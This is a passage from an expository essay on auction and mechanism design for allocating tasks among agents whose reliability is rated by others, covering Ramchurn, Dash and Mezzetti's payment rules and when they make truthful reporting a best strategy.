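The simulation also made learning easy, because every agent worked in every round and everyone saw the results. If there were only one task at a time, a good performer with a poor early record might never get the chance to improve it.

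More importantly, the simulation did not test whether agents would tell the truth. Apart from the bias in self-ratings, the agents reported what they had seen. A strategic agent might underrate a rival in one round to win work in a later one. Ramchurn's proof of truthfulness excludes this by assuming that agents care only about the current allocation. Dash also limits the guarantee to a single allocation and leaves repeated ones to future work.

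### Dash's version and the cost of computation

Dash's 2006 version distinguishes agents that request tasks from agents that perform them, although an agent can still do both. The requester now judges each task as either a success or a failure, whereas Ramchurn's version allowed degrees of success. Both versions use the same four-agent example and simulation figures.

The main addition is an analysis of how hard it is to find the best allocation. Requesters can ask for bundles of tasks, and performers can bid on bundles. In an ordinary auction for bundles, a request has the same value whoever does the work. With trust, its expected value depends on which performer gets each task, so the centre has to treat each request as many requests, one for each possible combination of performers. Dash shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

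Dash's solution has two stages. An algorithm first lists the possible ways to fill each request and discards those that could not be worth their cost. A standard optimisation program then picks the best combination. With 10 requests, 10 bids and 5 tasks, a brute-force search would consider about 6 × 10³² combinations. The first stage leaves at most a million candidates for the second.

### Why lying could still pay

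Ramchurn claims that truthful reporting is an ex-ante Nash equilibrium. This means that if the others are truthful, an agent that doesn't yet know their types does best on average by being truthful too. In the proof, Ramchurn first shows that an agent gains nothing from reporting false ratings as long as it reports its costs and values honestly. Ramchurn then argues that an agent would not misreport those either, because overstating a cost or understating a value makes it less likely to win a task or to get its own task done.

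The argument about ratings is correct, but agents have only a weak reason to be honest. Agent 2 makes zero profit whether it rates agent 3 at 0.8 or at 0, and if it chooses 0, the task goes to the wrong agent. Ramchurn adds that honest ratings help the centre choose performers that the rater thinks well of, but this matters only to agents with tasks of their own.

The argument about costs fails because a smaller chance of winning can be worth accepting if winning pays more, which is why bidders in an ordinary sealed-bid auction don't bid their true values. Here, each unit an agent adds to its reported cost takes one unit off its bonus until the bonus reaches zero. After that, the agent keeps every extra unit it claims, as long as it still wins.

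Agent 2's bonus is zero from the start. Ramchurn calculates that agent 2 would have done best to rate agent 3 at 0 and report a cost of 110 instead of 80. Its apparent welfare would then be 100, just above agent 3's 99.1. It would receive 110 and make a profit of 30, almost as much as it could have gained by lying under the rule of Porter and colleagues.

Ramchurn's defence is that agent 2 could know this only after everyone's types had become public, and that beforehand a higher cost might lose it the task. But knowing the task's value and the weight on its own ratings is enough for agent 2 to work out that rating its rivals at 0 lowers agent 3's apparent welfare by 33.6 and agent 1's by 25.2. It can therefore add 25 to its reported cost without losing to any rival it would have beaten honestly. The remaining risk is that the inflated cost makes the task not worth doing.

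Agent 1 can do more damage. Suppose it rates itself at 1 and both rivals at 0, and claims a cost of 60. The centre then sees the following:

| Performer | Trust | Reported cost | Apparent welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.68 | 60 | 82.8 |
| Agent 2 | 0.70 | 80 | 67 |
| Agent 3 | 0.63 | 50 | 82.3 |

Agent 1 wins and receives 60 for work that costs it 40. It keeps its profit of 20 whether or not it succeeds. According to the honest ratings, it has a 50% chance of failing, so expected welfare drops from 132.7 to 65, the same as if the centre had ignored reliability.

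Requesters can cheat too. Suppose agents 1 and 2 still submit ratings but cannot do the work, so agent 3 is the only candidate. Trust in agent 3 is about 0.817 without agent 4's ratings and 0.87 with them. Under the payment rule, agent 4 pays agent 3's cost of 50 plus its reported value for the task times the difference in trust, which comes to about 61. If it claimed that the task was worth only 100, it would pay about 55. It could avoid the extra charge by claiming that its trust function gives its own ratings no weight. Requesters can therefore lower their payments by misreporting their trust functions. Ramchurn had argued that they have no reason to do so, since these functions affect only who does their own tasks.

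A theorem that Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 had already given grounds for doubt. It states that efficiency is generally impossible when each agent has several pieces of private information that affect what an allocation is worth to others. Ramchurn argued that the theorem did not apply, because ratings affect a probability of success and not a value or cost directly. Dash added that the claim was only for an ex-ante equilibrium, which is weaker than an ex-post one. Neither reply closes the gap in the proof, since an agent can gain by overstating its costs even by the ex-ante standard. Dash's version also omits the passage in which Ramchurn shows how agent 2 could have gained.

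Ramchurn and colleagues, including Dash and Jennings, conceded the problem in 2009. They wrote that agents had strong incentives to overstate their probability of success, which could lead to inefficient allocations. Elsewhere they wrote that agents could have followed a "risky, but potentially profitable" strategy of overstating their costs or understating their values. Agent 1's lie connects the two descriptions, because overstating its reliability earns it nothing directly but lets it claim a higher cost and still win.

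They blame the fact that payments did not depend on whether the task succeeded. That explains why agent 1 could profit from work it was likely to fail at, but not why agent 2 could profit, since agent 2 always succeeds and would have collected any reward for success. Stopping agent 2 also requires a payment that does not depend on the cost the agent itself reports. The 2009 mechanism makes both changes.

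## The 2009 mechanism: every agent is paid on the outcome

The 2009 mechanism pays every agent according to whether the task succeeds, including agents that do none of the work. It builds on an idea from the economist Claudio Mezzetti, who had used it to get around Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem. Mezzetti later joined Ramchurn, Dash and Jennings as a co-author.

### Information that matters only to others

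*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) studies mechanisms that choose an efficient allocation and make truth-telling each agent's best strategy on average when everyone else is truthful. It does not require budget balance. Even with these weak requirements, if agents have several pieces of private information, such a mechanism is possible only in special cases where each agent's information affects its own value and the total value in the same proportions across the alternatives. Almost any change in the numbers breaks this condition.

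A theorem in the working version, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), fits ratings especially closely. It covers agents whose information affects other agents' values but not their own. If the efficient choice depends on that information, no mechanism can be both efficient and truthful.

The rendering example shows why. Suppose performer 2 once subcontracted work to performer 1 and knows how reliable it is. This matters to the company, but it doesn't change performer 2's costs. If the centre settles all payments before the work starts, the value performer 2 places on any combination of work and pay doesn't depend on its opinion of performer 1. So no payment can make it want to give a high rating when its opinion is high and a low one when its opinion is low. At best, the centre can make it indifferent to which rating it gives, as the 2004 payment rule did.

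Making performer 2 indifferent at one cost is not enough, because the centre doesn't know performer 2's cost either. Suppose a high rating of performer 1 lowers performer 2's chance of getting the job from 50% to 30%. The centre could offset this exactly with a fixed sum if performer 2's cost is 150. But if the cost is 151, performer 2 gains slightly more by avoiding the work, so it prefers to give the high rating whatever it believes. By the theorem, no set of payments avoids this problem, except at a few isolated costs.

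The theorem assumes that agents' information is statistically independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption. Independence is doubtful for ratings, since two requesters who have dealt with the same performer have probably seen similar results. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation would make some efficient mechanisms possible, but note that the known mechanisms of this kind are unintuitive and may need unlimited payments.

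Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that an efficient mechanism exists if the centre waits to finalise payments until agents find out what the allocation is worth to them. The impossibility results had assumed that payments must be final before then.

The working paper *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) explains this with two firms that want to drill for oil on the same land. Only firm 1 knows the amount of oil, *θ*, which lies between 0 and 2. The land is worth 2*θ* to firm 1 and 4*θ* − 2 to firm 2, so firm 2 should get it if *θ* is above 1. When *θ* is 1.5, the land is worth 3 to firm 1, which could keep it by reporting 0.5. Firm 1 will therefore report honestly only if doing so brings it at least 3 more in payments than reporting 0.5. But then, when *θ* is 0.5, firm 1 would report 1.5, giving up land worth 1 to collect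 the extra 3.

In Mezzetti's solution, firm 2 reports its profit after drilling and the centre pays firm 1 that amount. Firm 1 then earns 2*θ* if it keeps the land or 4*θ* − 2 if firm 2 gets it. When *θ* is 1.5, these are 3 and 4, and when *θ* is 0.5, they are 1 and 0. Firm 1 therefore wants the land to go to whichever firm would profit more from it. The centre can recover the money by charging firm 2 an amount based on firm 1's report.

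Firm 2's own payment doesn't depend on the profit it reports, so it gains nothing by either lying or being honest. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) describes this as a weak guarantee of truthfulness and credits Nath and Zoeter with a version in which honesty is strictly better. In both versions, agents must be able to observe what the allocation was worth to them. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) offers payments for when they can't, or when a second round of reports is impractical.

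Task allocation needs no second round if everyone can see whether the task succeeded. The centre can then work out from the outcome what the allocation was worth to the requester.

### Why the obvious extension fails

Paying only the winner according to the outcome is not enough to make agents truthful. Ramchurn and colleagues show this by adding ratings to Porter and colleagues' mechanism in the simplest way. The centre allocates the task using everyone's ratings and pays the winner as before, *V* − *W* on success and −*W* on failure, where *V* is the task's value and *W* is the best expected welfare without the winner. The centre now calculates *W* from the other agents' ratings alone, so that the winner cannot lower it by underrating its rivals.

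In the paper's example, the task is worth 1, two agents can do it at no cost, and trust is the average of the two ratings.

| | Rating of agent 1 | Rating of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Given by agent 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Given by agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trust | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If both agents are honest, agent 2 wins and agent 1 earns nothing. If agent 1 instead rates agent 2 at 0, trust in agent 2 falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Without agent 1's ratings, the only evidence about agent 2 is its own rating of 0.6, so *W* is 0.6. Agent 1's true probability of success is 0.7, so it gains 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, while expected welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

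The problem is that *W* is too low. When agent 1 takes the task, the requester loses the 0.8 that agent 2 would have produced, but agent 1 pays only 0.6 because the centre has discarded the evidence that agent 2 would produce more.

The charge can also be too high. Suppose agent 1 rates itself 0.9 and agent 2 0.2, while agent 2 rates agent 1 0.6 and itself 0.9. Agent 1 should win because its trust is 0.75 and agent 2's is 0.55. But without agent 1's ratings, agent 2 appears to be worth 0.9, so agent 1 would lose 0.15 on average by winning. It would do better to underrate itself so that agent 2 gets the task.

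### Paying the losers as well

The 2009 mechanism keeps the same allocation rule. Every agent reports its cost and its ratings, and the centre picks the agent with the highest *VT* − *c*, where *T* is the trust in that agent and *c* is its reported cost. If this is negative for everyone, nobody gets the task. The change is in the payments, which the centre makes after it sees the outcome:

| Agent | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
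|---|---|---|
| The winner, *i* | *V* − *Bᵢ* | −*Bᵢ* |
| Each loser, *k* | *V* − *cᵢ* − *Bₖ* | −*cᵢ* − *Bₖ* |

Here *cᵢ* is the winner's reported cost, and *B* is an amount the centre sets separately for each agent without using that agent's own reports.

Apart from the *B* term, every agent gets the full value of a successful task and bears the full cost of the work. The winner incurs that cost directly, and the centre deducts the same amount from each loser's payment. In the two-agent example with *B* set to zero, agent 1 expects 0.8 if agent 2 does the task and 0.7 if it does the task itself. Agent 1 therefore loses 0.1 by telling the lie that previously earned it 0.1.

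The proof that truth is a best strategy works in the same way for any agent *i*:

1. If *i* wins, its expected utility is *VTᵢ* − *cᵢ* − *Bᵢ*. It pays its true cost, and the task succeeds as often as *i* really succeeds.
2. If another agent *k* wins, *i*'s expected utility is *VTₖ* − *cₖ* − *Bᵢ*.
3. In both cases, *i* gets the expected welfare of the chosen allocation minus *Bᵢ*. Since *i*'s reports do not affect *Bᵢ*, they matter only because they help determine who does the task.
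4. The centre chooses the allocation with the highest expected welfare according to the reports. If *i* is truthful, the centre therefore maximises exactly what *i* wants it to maximise. A false report can only produce the same allocation or one that is no better for *i*.

This is the VCG argument, and it still holds when values are interdependent because a false rating changes the estimate but not how often the task succeeds. It also holds for any trust function, because it doesn't depend on how the function combines the ratings.

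Steps 1 and 2 calculate trust from *i*'s true ratings and the others' reported ratings. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore call truthful reporting a dominant strategy for agents who take the other ratings at face value. An agent who suspects that a rival has exaggerated may prefer to adjust its own ratings to compensate. For such agents, they claim only ex-post Nash incentive compatibility.

The lies that defeated the 2004 mechanism now reduce the liar's expected utility. In the four-agent example, agent 2 can still win the task by rating agent 3 at 0 and claiming a cost of 110, but its expected utility falls from 132.7 − *B₂* to 130 − *B₂*. Claiming a higher cost doesn't raise its payment. Agent 1's lie, which reduced expected welfare to 65, would now lower its own expected utility by 67.7.

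As under Porter and colleagues' rule, an agent loses nothing by telling a lie that doesn't change the allocation. For example, agent 2 could rate agent 3 at 0.9 instead of 0.8, and agent 3 would still win.

### How much to subtract

The choice of *B* does not affect truthfulness, but it greatly affects what the centre pays. If *B* were zero in the four-agent example, agents 1, 2 and 3 would each expect a profit of 132.7. The requester would pay 448.1 on average, including agent 3's cost of 50, for work with an expected value of 182.7.

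Ramchurn and colleagues first consider a fixed *B*. Two agents can again do a task worth 1 at no cost, but now the centre knows that every rating is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. It sets *B* to 0.6, so each agent receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. The averages depend on how reliable the winner is:

| Winner's probability of success | Average payment to each agent | Total payment | Left for the centre |
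|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No agent expects to lose money, and the centre's expected profit is always positive. But the centre makes less when the winner is more reliable, because an extra 0.1 in the probability of success is worth 0.1 to the centre, which has to pay an extra 0.1 to each of the two agents.

Suppose ratings of 0.3 are also possible. If both agents have only a 0.3 chance of success, they will take part only if *B* is no higher than 0.3. With *B* at 0.3, each agent receives 0.7 on success and pays 0.3 on failure. If the winner's probability of success is 0.8, the centre pays out 1 on average for a task worth 0.8. The centre could keep *B* at 0.6, but unreliable agents would then stay away and some tasks worth doing would not be done. Ramchurn and colleagues leave open how best to make this trade-off.

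They do show how to set *B* more precisely if the centre wants everyone to take part. The VCG mechanism would subtract the best expected welfare the others could reach without agent *i*. Here, that figure depends on *i*'s ratings of the others, which the centre can't use. Leaving those ratings out would keep the mechanism truthful, but an honest agent might then expect to lose, as agent 1 did when it was charged 0.9 for a task worth 0.75.

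The centre therefore assumes the worst. For each agent *i*, it considers every set of ratings that *i* could have submitted and finds the one that makes the others' prospects look poorest:

*Bᵢ* = the lowest value, over all ratings *i* could give, of the best expected welfare without *i* as a performer

The expected welfare of the chosen allocation can't be lower than this, because agent *i*'s true ratings are at least as favourable to the others as the worst possible ones, and having *i* available for work cannot reduce the best result. A truthful agent therefore never expects to lose.

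In the four-agent example, let agent 4 act as both requester and centre. To find *B₁*, it replaces agent 1's ratings of agents 2 and 3 with zeros. Agent 3 is still the better of the two, with an expected welfare of 82.3. The same calculation for the other agents gives these payments:

| Agent | *B* | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 82.3 | 77.7 | −132.3 | 50.4 |
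| Agent 2 | 99.1 | 60.9 | −149.1 | 33.6 |
| Agent 3, which does the task | 109 | 101 | −109 | 23.7 |

Agent 1 is the least reliable performer and does no work, but it makes the largest profit. The mechanism pays it for its ratings, which have a weight of 0.3 in agent 4's trust function. Agent 1's rating of 0.8 for agent 3 adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 210 = 50.4 to the expected value of hiring agent 3, which equals agent 1's profit. When the trust function is a weighted average, no loser's expected profit can exceed the amount its own ratings add. Since the weights sum to 1, the losers' combined expected profit cannot exceed the expected value of the task, however many losers there are.

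On average, agent 4 keeps 25 of the expected welfare of 132.7. If agent 3 succeeds, agent 4 pays 239.6 for a task worth 210, and if agent 3 fails, agent 4 collects 390.4. The mechanism also exposes agents with no control over the work to risk. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, only the winner could owe money, but here agents 1 and 2 each owe more than 130 if agent 3 fails.

The centre may also lose money on average. In the two-agent example where agent 1 rated agent 2 at 1, *B* is 0.3 for both agents if ratings can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each agent then expects 0.5, so the centre pays 1 in total for a task with an expected value of 0.8.

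Ramchurn and colleagues argue that high payments can be worthwhile when getting the best performer matters more than immediate profit. One of their examples is a government that wants good infrastructure but wants construction firms to survive too. Another is a film company that hires a video editor for a possible blockbuster and hopes success will bring it more contracts.

### Many requesters and many tasks

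The generalised version allows any number of requesters and tasks, and an agent can be both a requester and a performer. The film company might use it to let its business units do work for one another. The centre is now a clearing house that matches requests with offers and handles the payments.

Agents can state values and costs for sets of tasks. For example, a requester might value three tasks at 100 if all are completed, 10 if only the first two are, and nothing otherwise. If three different performers each succeed nine times in ten, the chance that all three tasks succeed is 0.729, and the chance that only the third fails is 0.081. The expected value of the request is 100 × 0.729 + 10 × 0.081 = 73.71. This assumes that the performers succeed or fail independently.

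The centre chooses the allocation with the highest total expected value minus cost. After the work, each agent *i* receives

(value of the completed tasks to the other requesters) − (costs of the other performers) − *Bᵢ*.

The values and costs are those the other agents reported. Agent *i* also gets the value of its own completed tasks and bears its own costs, so its expected utility is again the total expected welfare minus *Bᵢ*. The proof is then the same as before.

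Ramchurn and colleagues use a simple case to show how large the payments are. Each of *n* agents wants one task done, which is worth 1 to it, and nobody has any costs. Trust is the average of all the ratings, and the centre knows that no rating is below *x*. Suppose there are ten agents and every rating is 0.9, so the ten tasks have a total expected value of 9. The other nine requesters' tasks are worth 8.1 on average. If *x* is 0.5, the centre finds *Bᵢ* by replacing *i*'s ratings with 0.5, which lowers trust to 0.86 and gives 9 × 0.86 = 7.74. Each agent therefore receives 8.1 − 7.74 = 0.36 on average, and the payments total 3.6. If *x* is 0, they total 8.1. The payments are smaller when the centre can rule out more low ratings in advance.

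They conclude that the centre always profits in this case, because the total value of the tasks is greater than the payments. This is true if the centre owns that value, as a parent company does when its own units request the tasks. But under the payment rule, the requesters keep the value of their tasks, so an independent clearing house would get none of it and would be short by 3.6 or 8.1.

Like the VCG mechanism, this one does not balance its budget. The mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet does, but it would not work here because it requires everyone to know how the types are distributed. Ramchurn and colleagues also mention a compromise by David Parkes, Jayant Kalagnanam and Marta Eso, who balance the budget while keeping payments as close as possible to VCG payments. The best version of this compromise reaches about 80% efficiency and leaves agents some incentive to lie.

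### Finding the best allocation

The centre also has to be able to compute the allocation. As Dash had found with the earlier mechanism, trust makes this harder because the value of a request depends on who does each part of it. Suppose 20 requesters each want the same five tasks done and 15 performers each offer to do any of them. Each request can be filled in 15⁵ ways, so the centre has to consider 20 × 15⁵ = 15,187,500 possibilities. With ten tasks, there would be more than ten trillion.

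Ramchurn and colleagues prove that this problem, like Dash's, is NP-complete. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation in every case. They solve it with an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each unknown is 1 or 0, for yes or no. There is one for every way of filling a request and one for every performer's bid. The program maximises the expected value of the chosen requests minus the cost of the chosen bids, subject to these rules:

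- Each requester can have at most one of its alternative requests filled.
- Each performer can have at most one of its alternative bids accepted.
- If a filled request relies on a performer for a task, the centre must accept a bid from that performer that includes the task.

They tested the program on randomly generated problems with 20 requesters and 15 performers, using a computer with two 3 GHz processors. Most agents bid on only some of the tasks, so the problems were smaller than the extreme cases above.

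| Tasks | Runs | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 50 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 3 days |

A modern computer would be faster, but the time would still grow exponentially with the number of tasks. Adding agents affected the time much less than adding tasks did. The centre can count the possible combinations before it starts, so it can limit the number of bids if the problem looks too large.

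The centre must also calculate *B* for every agent. If a higher rating always means higher trust, the worst ratings an agent could give are the lowest ones allowed, so each *B* takes one more run of the program. With a more complicated trust function, the centre would also have to search through the possible ratings.

Stopping at a reasonably good allocation would save time, but it could undermine truthfulness, because the proof relies on the centre finding the best allocation according to the reports. If the centre sometimes misses it, an agent may gain by submitting a false report that leads the centre to a better allocation.

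### A market without central allocation

When many traders come and go, collecting everyone's ratings and solving one large problem may be impractical. In *Continuous Double Auctions with Execution Uncertainty*, van Valkenhoef, Ramchurn and colleagues instead let each trader decide whom to trust. They start from the continuous double auction, which many stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid is at least as high as an asking price.

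This works well for identical goods from reliable sellers, but a buyer may be matched with a seller who asks a low price but rarely delivers. Exchanges usually deal with this risk by requiring traders to deposit money as a guarantee, which keeps out those who can't afford it. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues instead add a commitment stage. When a bid and an asking price match, the trade happens only if both traders agree to it. Each trader decides using its private estimate of the other's reliability.

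For example, suppose a service is worth 8 to a buyer, and a seller can provide it at a cost of 5 but succeeds only 85% of the time. The buyer bids 7 and the seller asks for 6.8, so an ordinary auction would match them at the midpoint of 6.9. But the buyer has to pay even if the seller fails, and the service is worth only 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 to the buyer on average, so the buyer refuses. If the seller lowers its ask to 6.4, the midpoint becomes 6.7 and both agree.

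No trader has to reveal its trust estimates, so there are no ratings to lie about. The drawback is that the market doesn't combine what different traders know. The design doesn't specify how traders learn, which may be from past trades or an outside source, and it gives them no reason to share information.

van Valkenhoef and colleagues tested the market in simulations with 50 buyers and 50 sellers. The buyers valued the good at between 10 and 12, and the sellers' costs were between 6 and 8. Traders chose their prices at random, avoiding any that would lose them money if the trade succeeded. The simulations covered 65 combinations of the average and the spread of the sellers' reliability, with 300 runs for each version of the market.

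Buyers who knew every seller's exact reliability did significantly better than buyers in the ordinary auction in 57 of the 65 combinations, and never significantly worse. Most of the advantage came from avoiding bad trades. In the ordinary auction, unreliable sellers made large profits at the buyers' expense. Knowing only the sellers' average reliability also helped, but knowing each seller's exact reliability was significantly better in 43 combinations.

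Other tests added random errors to the buyers' estimates, since exact knowledge is unrealistic, and used sellers who were all equally reliable. When the sellers succeeded at least 80% of the time, the errors made almost no difference, because nearly every trade was worth making. When the sellers were less reliable, the buyers' results worsened roughly in proportion to the size of the errors, because some buyers overestimated the sellers and accepted bad trades.

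These simulations test the market's rules but not its resistance to strategic behaviour, because every trader followed the same simple strategy. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues do not prove that honest bidding is a best strategy. The random bids also affected who gained from trade. When every seller succeeded 60% of the time, nearly all the profit went to sellers, because buyers considered reliability when accepting a trade but not when choosing how much to bid.

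## What the proof of truthfulness assumes

Under the 2009 mechanism, each agent receives the expected welfare of the chosen allocation minus an amount the agent cannot influence. This makes agents truthful only if they believe one another's ratings, someone reports the outcome honestly, and the trust function gives the real chance of success. The agents must also be risk-neutral, care only about the current round, act alone and use one identity each.

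### Believing the other agents' ratings

Ramchurn and colleagues call truthful reporting a dominant strategy only for agents who take the others' ratings at face value. Suppose two agents can do a task worth 1 at no cost, and trust in each agent is the average of their ratings. Agent 1 honestly rates both agents at 0.7. Agent 2 also rates agent 1 at 0.7, but it believes it deserves 0.6 itself and reports 0.8. This raises trust in agent 2 from 0.65 to 0.75, above agent 1's 0.7, so agent 2 gets the task. Agent 1 could prevent this by rating agent 2 at 0.5. The table shows agent 1's expected utility before the centre subtracts the fixed amount *B*.

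| What agent 1 believes | Agent 1 is honest, so agent 2 works | Agent 1 underrates agent 2 and works itself |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's report of 0.8 is true | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Agent 2's true figure is 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Honesty is best only in the first row. A dominant strategy in the usual sense would have to be best in both, so the guarantee is ex-post Nash.

Ramchurn and colleagues defend their assumption as natural when the history of dealings is public, as on eBay or Amazon. But if the centre can read that history, it has less need to ask for ratings. A better defence is that agent 2's lie also lowers its own expected utility, from 0.70 to 0.65. An agent that expects honesty from the others therefore has no reason to start lying. This doesn't protect against an agent that wants the job for some outside benefit.

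False ratings can also make an honest agent lose money by taking part. Suppose agent 1 rates agent 2 at 0.2, and agent 2 knows it always fails but claims it is certain to succeed. If agent 2 gets the task, agent 1 thinks the chance of success is 0.6, but it is really 0.1. Under the worst-case rule for setting *B*, the centre subtracts 0.5 from agent 1's payment, so agent 1 expects to gain 0.1 but loses 0.4 on average.

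*Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that honesty cannot be expected to be a dominant strategy when agents' values are interdependent, because one agent's false report can make the centre overcharge another. Later designs have the same limit. In *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026), participants first report a probability distribution over their types and later report the type that occurs. Honesty is a dominant strategy in the second stage, but in the first it is a best strategy only if the others are honest.

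Hard evidence can help make agents truthful. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) studies agents who may be aware of different possibilities, and contrasts its mechanism with Mezzetti's, which is truthful only in ex-post equilibrium. Its mechanism relies on awareness working like evidence, which an agent can hide but not invent. Ratings would be more like such evidence if agents had to back them with records they could not forge.

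### Reporting the outcome honestly

The payments also depend on someone saying truthfully whether the task succeeded. If the requester is also the centre, it has a strong reason to lie. In the 2009 example where two agents each receive 0.4 after a success and pay 0.6 after a failure, the centre pays out 0.8 in total or collects 1.2. Suppose the task, worth 1, has succeeded:

| What the centre does | Value of the work | Payments | Total |
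|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the success | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Denies it and uses the work anyway | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Denies it and returns the work | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Denying the success saves the centre 2, twice the value of the task. In general, the saving is the value of the task multiplied by the number of agents the centre pays, so agent 4 would save 3 × 210 = 630 in the four-agent example.

The temptation to lie is smaller under the rule of Porter and colleagues, where only the winner's payment depends on the outcome. Under that rule, a company that had to return the work it rejected would gain nothing by lying. Paying the losers removes this safeguard, because the centre in the table gains 1 even if it returns the work.

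The lie may also be hard to detect. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) describes auctions as open to cheating when the seller can break the rules in ways that have "innocent explanations" given what the bidders can see. A company that rejects images can always say they fell short of its standards. It could also overstate *B*, which depends on ratings the other agents submitted privately.

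Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a requester will not bankrupt its chosen performer with an undeserved fine, because it will want the performer to be available next time. This may restrain a requester that depends on one small supplier, but a fine of 0.6 won't bankrupt every firm. In their example, the centre might even be better off if one of the two agents disappeared. It keeps 0.4 on average when the winner's chance of success is 0.8, but with only one agent left to pay, it would keep 0.6, whether that agent's chance of success was 0.6 or 0.8. The reply also relies on future rounds, which the proof leaves out.

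Economists have studied the same problem in employment, where a manager's private opinion determines a worker's bonus. As Lang (2023) recounts, they often conclude that the employer must not benefit from money it withholds after a bad evaluation, and must instead destroy it or give it to someone else. Economists call this money burning. *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) examines this remedy for a buyer who privately learns something about a seller's costs after the event.

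To gain nothing by lying in the two-agent example, the centre would have to pay a net 0.8 whatever it reported. After a failure, it would therefore give a third party the 1.2 it collected plus another 0.8. If the winner's chance of success were 0.8, this would reduce the centre's average profit from 0.4 to zero. The third party could restore that profit by paying the centre 0.4 in advance for the right to the money. But the third party would then gain from every reported failure and might bribe the centre to report one.

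Other remedies fit this mechanism less well. Macleod (2003) found in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* that the best contract under private evaluation varies pay less than a contract based on verifiable performance. The 2009 mechanism can't reduce the variation in pay, because its proof requires every agent to gain exactly the value of the task when it succeeds. Lang shows that contracts that tie pay partly to chance can be more efficient than fixed rules, and notes that an ongoing relationship can replace money burning.

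The incentives are different in the version with many requesters, where the requester is not the centre. A requester's payment then depends on the outcomes of other agents' tasks and not on its own, so it gains nothing directly and loses nothing by falsely reporting a failure. Every other agent loses the reported value of the task, so a requester could lie to hurt a competitor. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* points out that later reports can depend on earlier ones if the centre reveals them, so a requester might also punish an agent that had given it a poor rating.

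In this case, even a slight wish to keep a performer solvent would stop a requester from inventing a failure. But the same wish would lead it to report a success when the performer had failed. The centre would then have to pay every other agent for work that nobody received. An independent inspector would remove both problems, if the inspector could judge the work by the requester's standard.

### What the trust function has to get right

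Ramchurn and colleagues say that their mechanism works with any trust function. In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016) state that the mechanism is truthful in ex-post Nash equilibrium for all possible types if and only if agents are risk-neutral and the trust function is multilinear. They describe the 2009 result as covering only weighted averages.

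A trust function *f* is multilinear if it changes in a straight line with each rating while the other ratings stay fixed. For any one rating *r*, this means

*f*(*r*) = *r* × *f*(1) + (1 − *r*) × *f*(0).

A weighted average of the ratings is multilinear, and so is their product. The lower of two ratings, which a cautious company might use as its trust value, is not multilinear. If the ratings are 0.6 and 0.8, trust is 0.6, but applying the formula to the first rating gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48.

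Whether this matters depends on what triggers the payments. In the 2009 model, the task receives a single verdict, and the trust function gives the probability that this verdict is "success". The cautious company's function is therefore fine if ratings of 0.6 and 0.8 do mean a 0.6 chance of success.

Suppose instead that each rater judges the finished work by its own standard, and the task counts as a success only if both approve. Their verdicts are independent.

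| Performer | Ratings | Lower rating | Chance that both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The company picks A, but B is more likely to satisfy both raters. If the task is worth 1 and has no cost, an agent paid according to the outcome expects to receive 0.02 more when B does it. The agent whose honest rating of A is 0.6 can get the task assigned to B by reporting 0.4 instead, so it gains by lying even though the other agent is honest.

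More generally, the centre could apply the trust function to the verdicts, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. If the verdicts are independent, the function must be multilinear for the average result to equal the trust calculated from the ratings for every set of ratings. This gives the multilinearity requirement a clear purpose, although Zhao and colleagues do not describe separate verdicts.

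They present the result as a corollary of their theorems on risk neutrality and omit the proof. They sketch the idea that putting one multilinear function inside another gives a multilinear function, but this supports only the "if" half. Their model also defines trust as the performer's true probability of success, so the 2009 argument appears to apply to it whatever form the trust function takes. The "only if" half therefore looks too strong when there is a single verdict.

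Even a weighted average can fail if agents disagree with its weights. Suppose agent 1 rates performer A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, while agent 2 rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.9. Equal weights give A 0.7 and B 0.75, so B gets the task. But if agent 1 has much more experience, it may believe that its own ratings should get four-fifths of the weight. It would then put A's chance of success at 0.82 and B's at 0.66, and would rather give B a false rating of 0 than let B get the task.

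Agents must therefore accept the trust function as the right way to combine the evidence. One fix is for the centre to ask how many past dealings each rating is based on, so that it can give more weight to longer records. Ramchurn and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights may be uncertain and suggest learning them over repeated interactions, but they warn that agents could lose significantly in the meantime.

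### Risk and the ability to pay

The proof uses only average payments, so it assumes agents are indifferent to risk. In the four-agent example, agent 1 does no work but receives 77.7 if agent 3 succeeds and pays 132.3 if agent 3 fails, for an average of 50.4. If agent 2, which never fails, did the work instead, agent 1 would receive 47.7 for certain.

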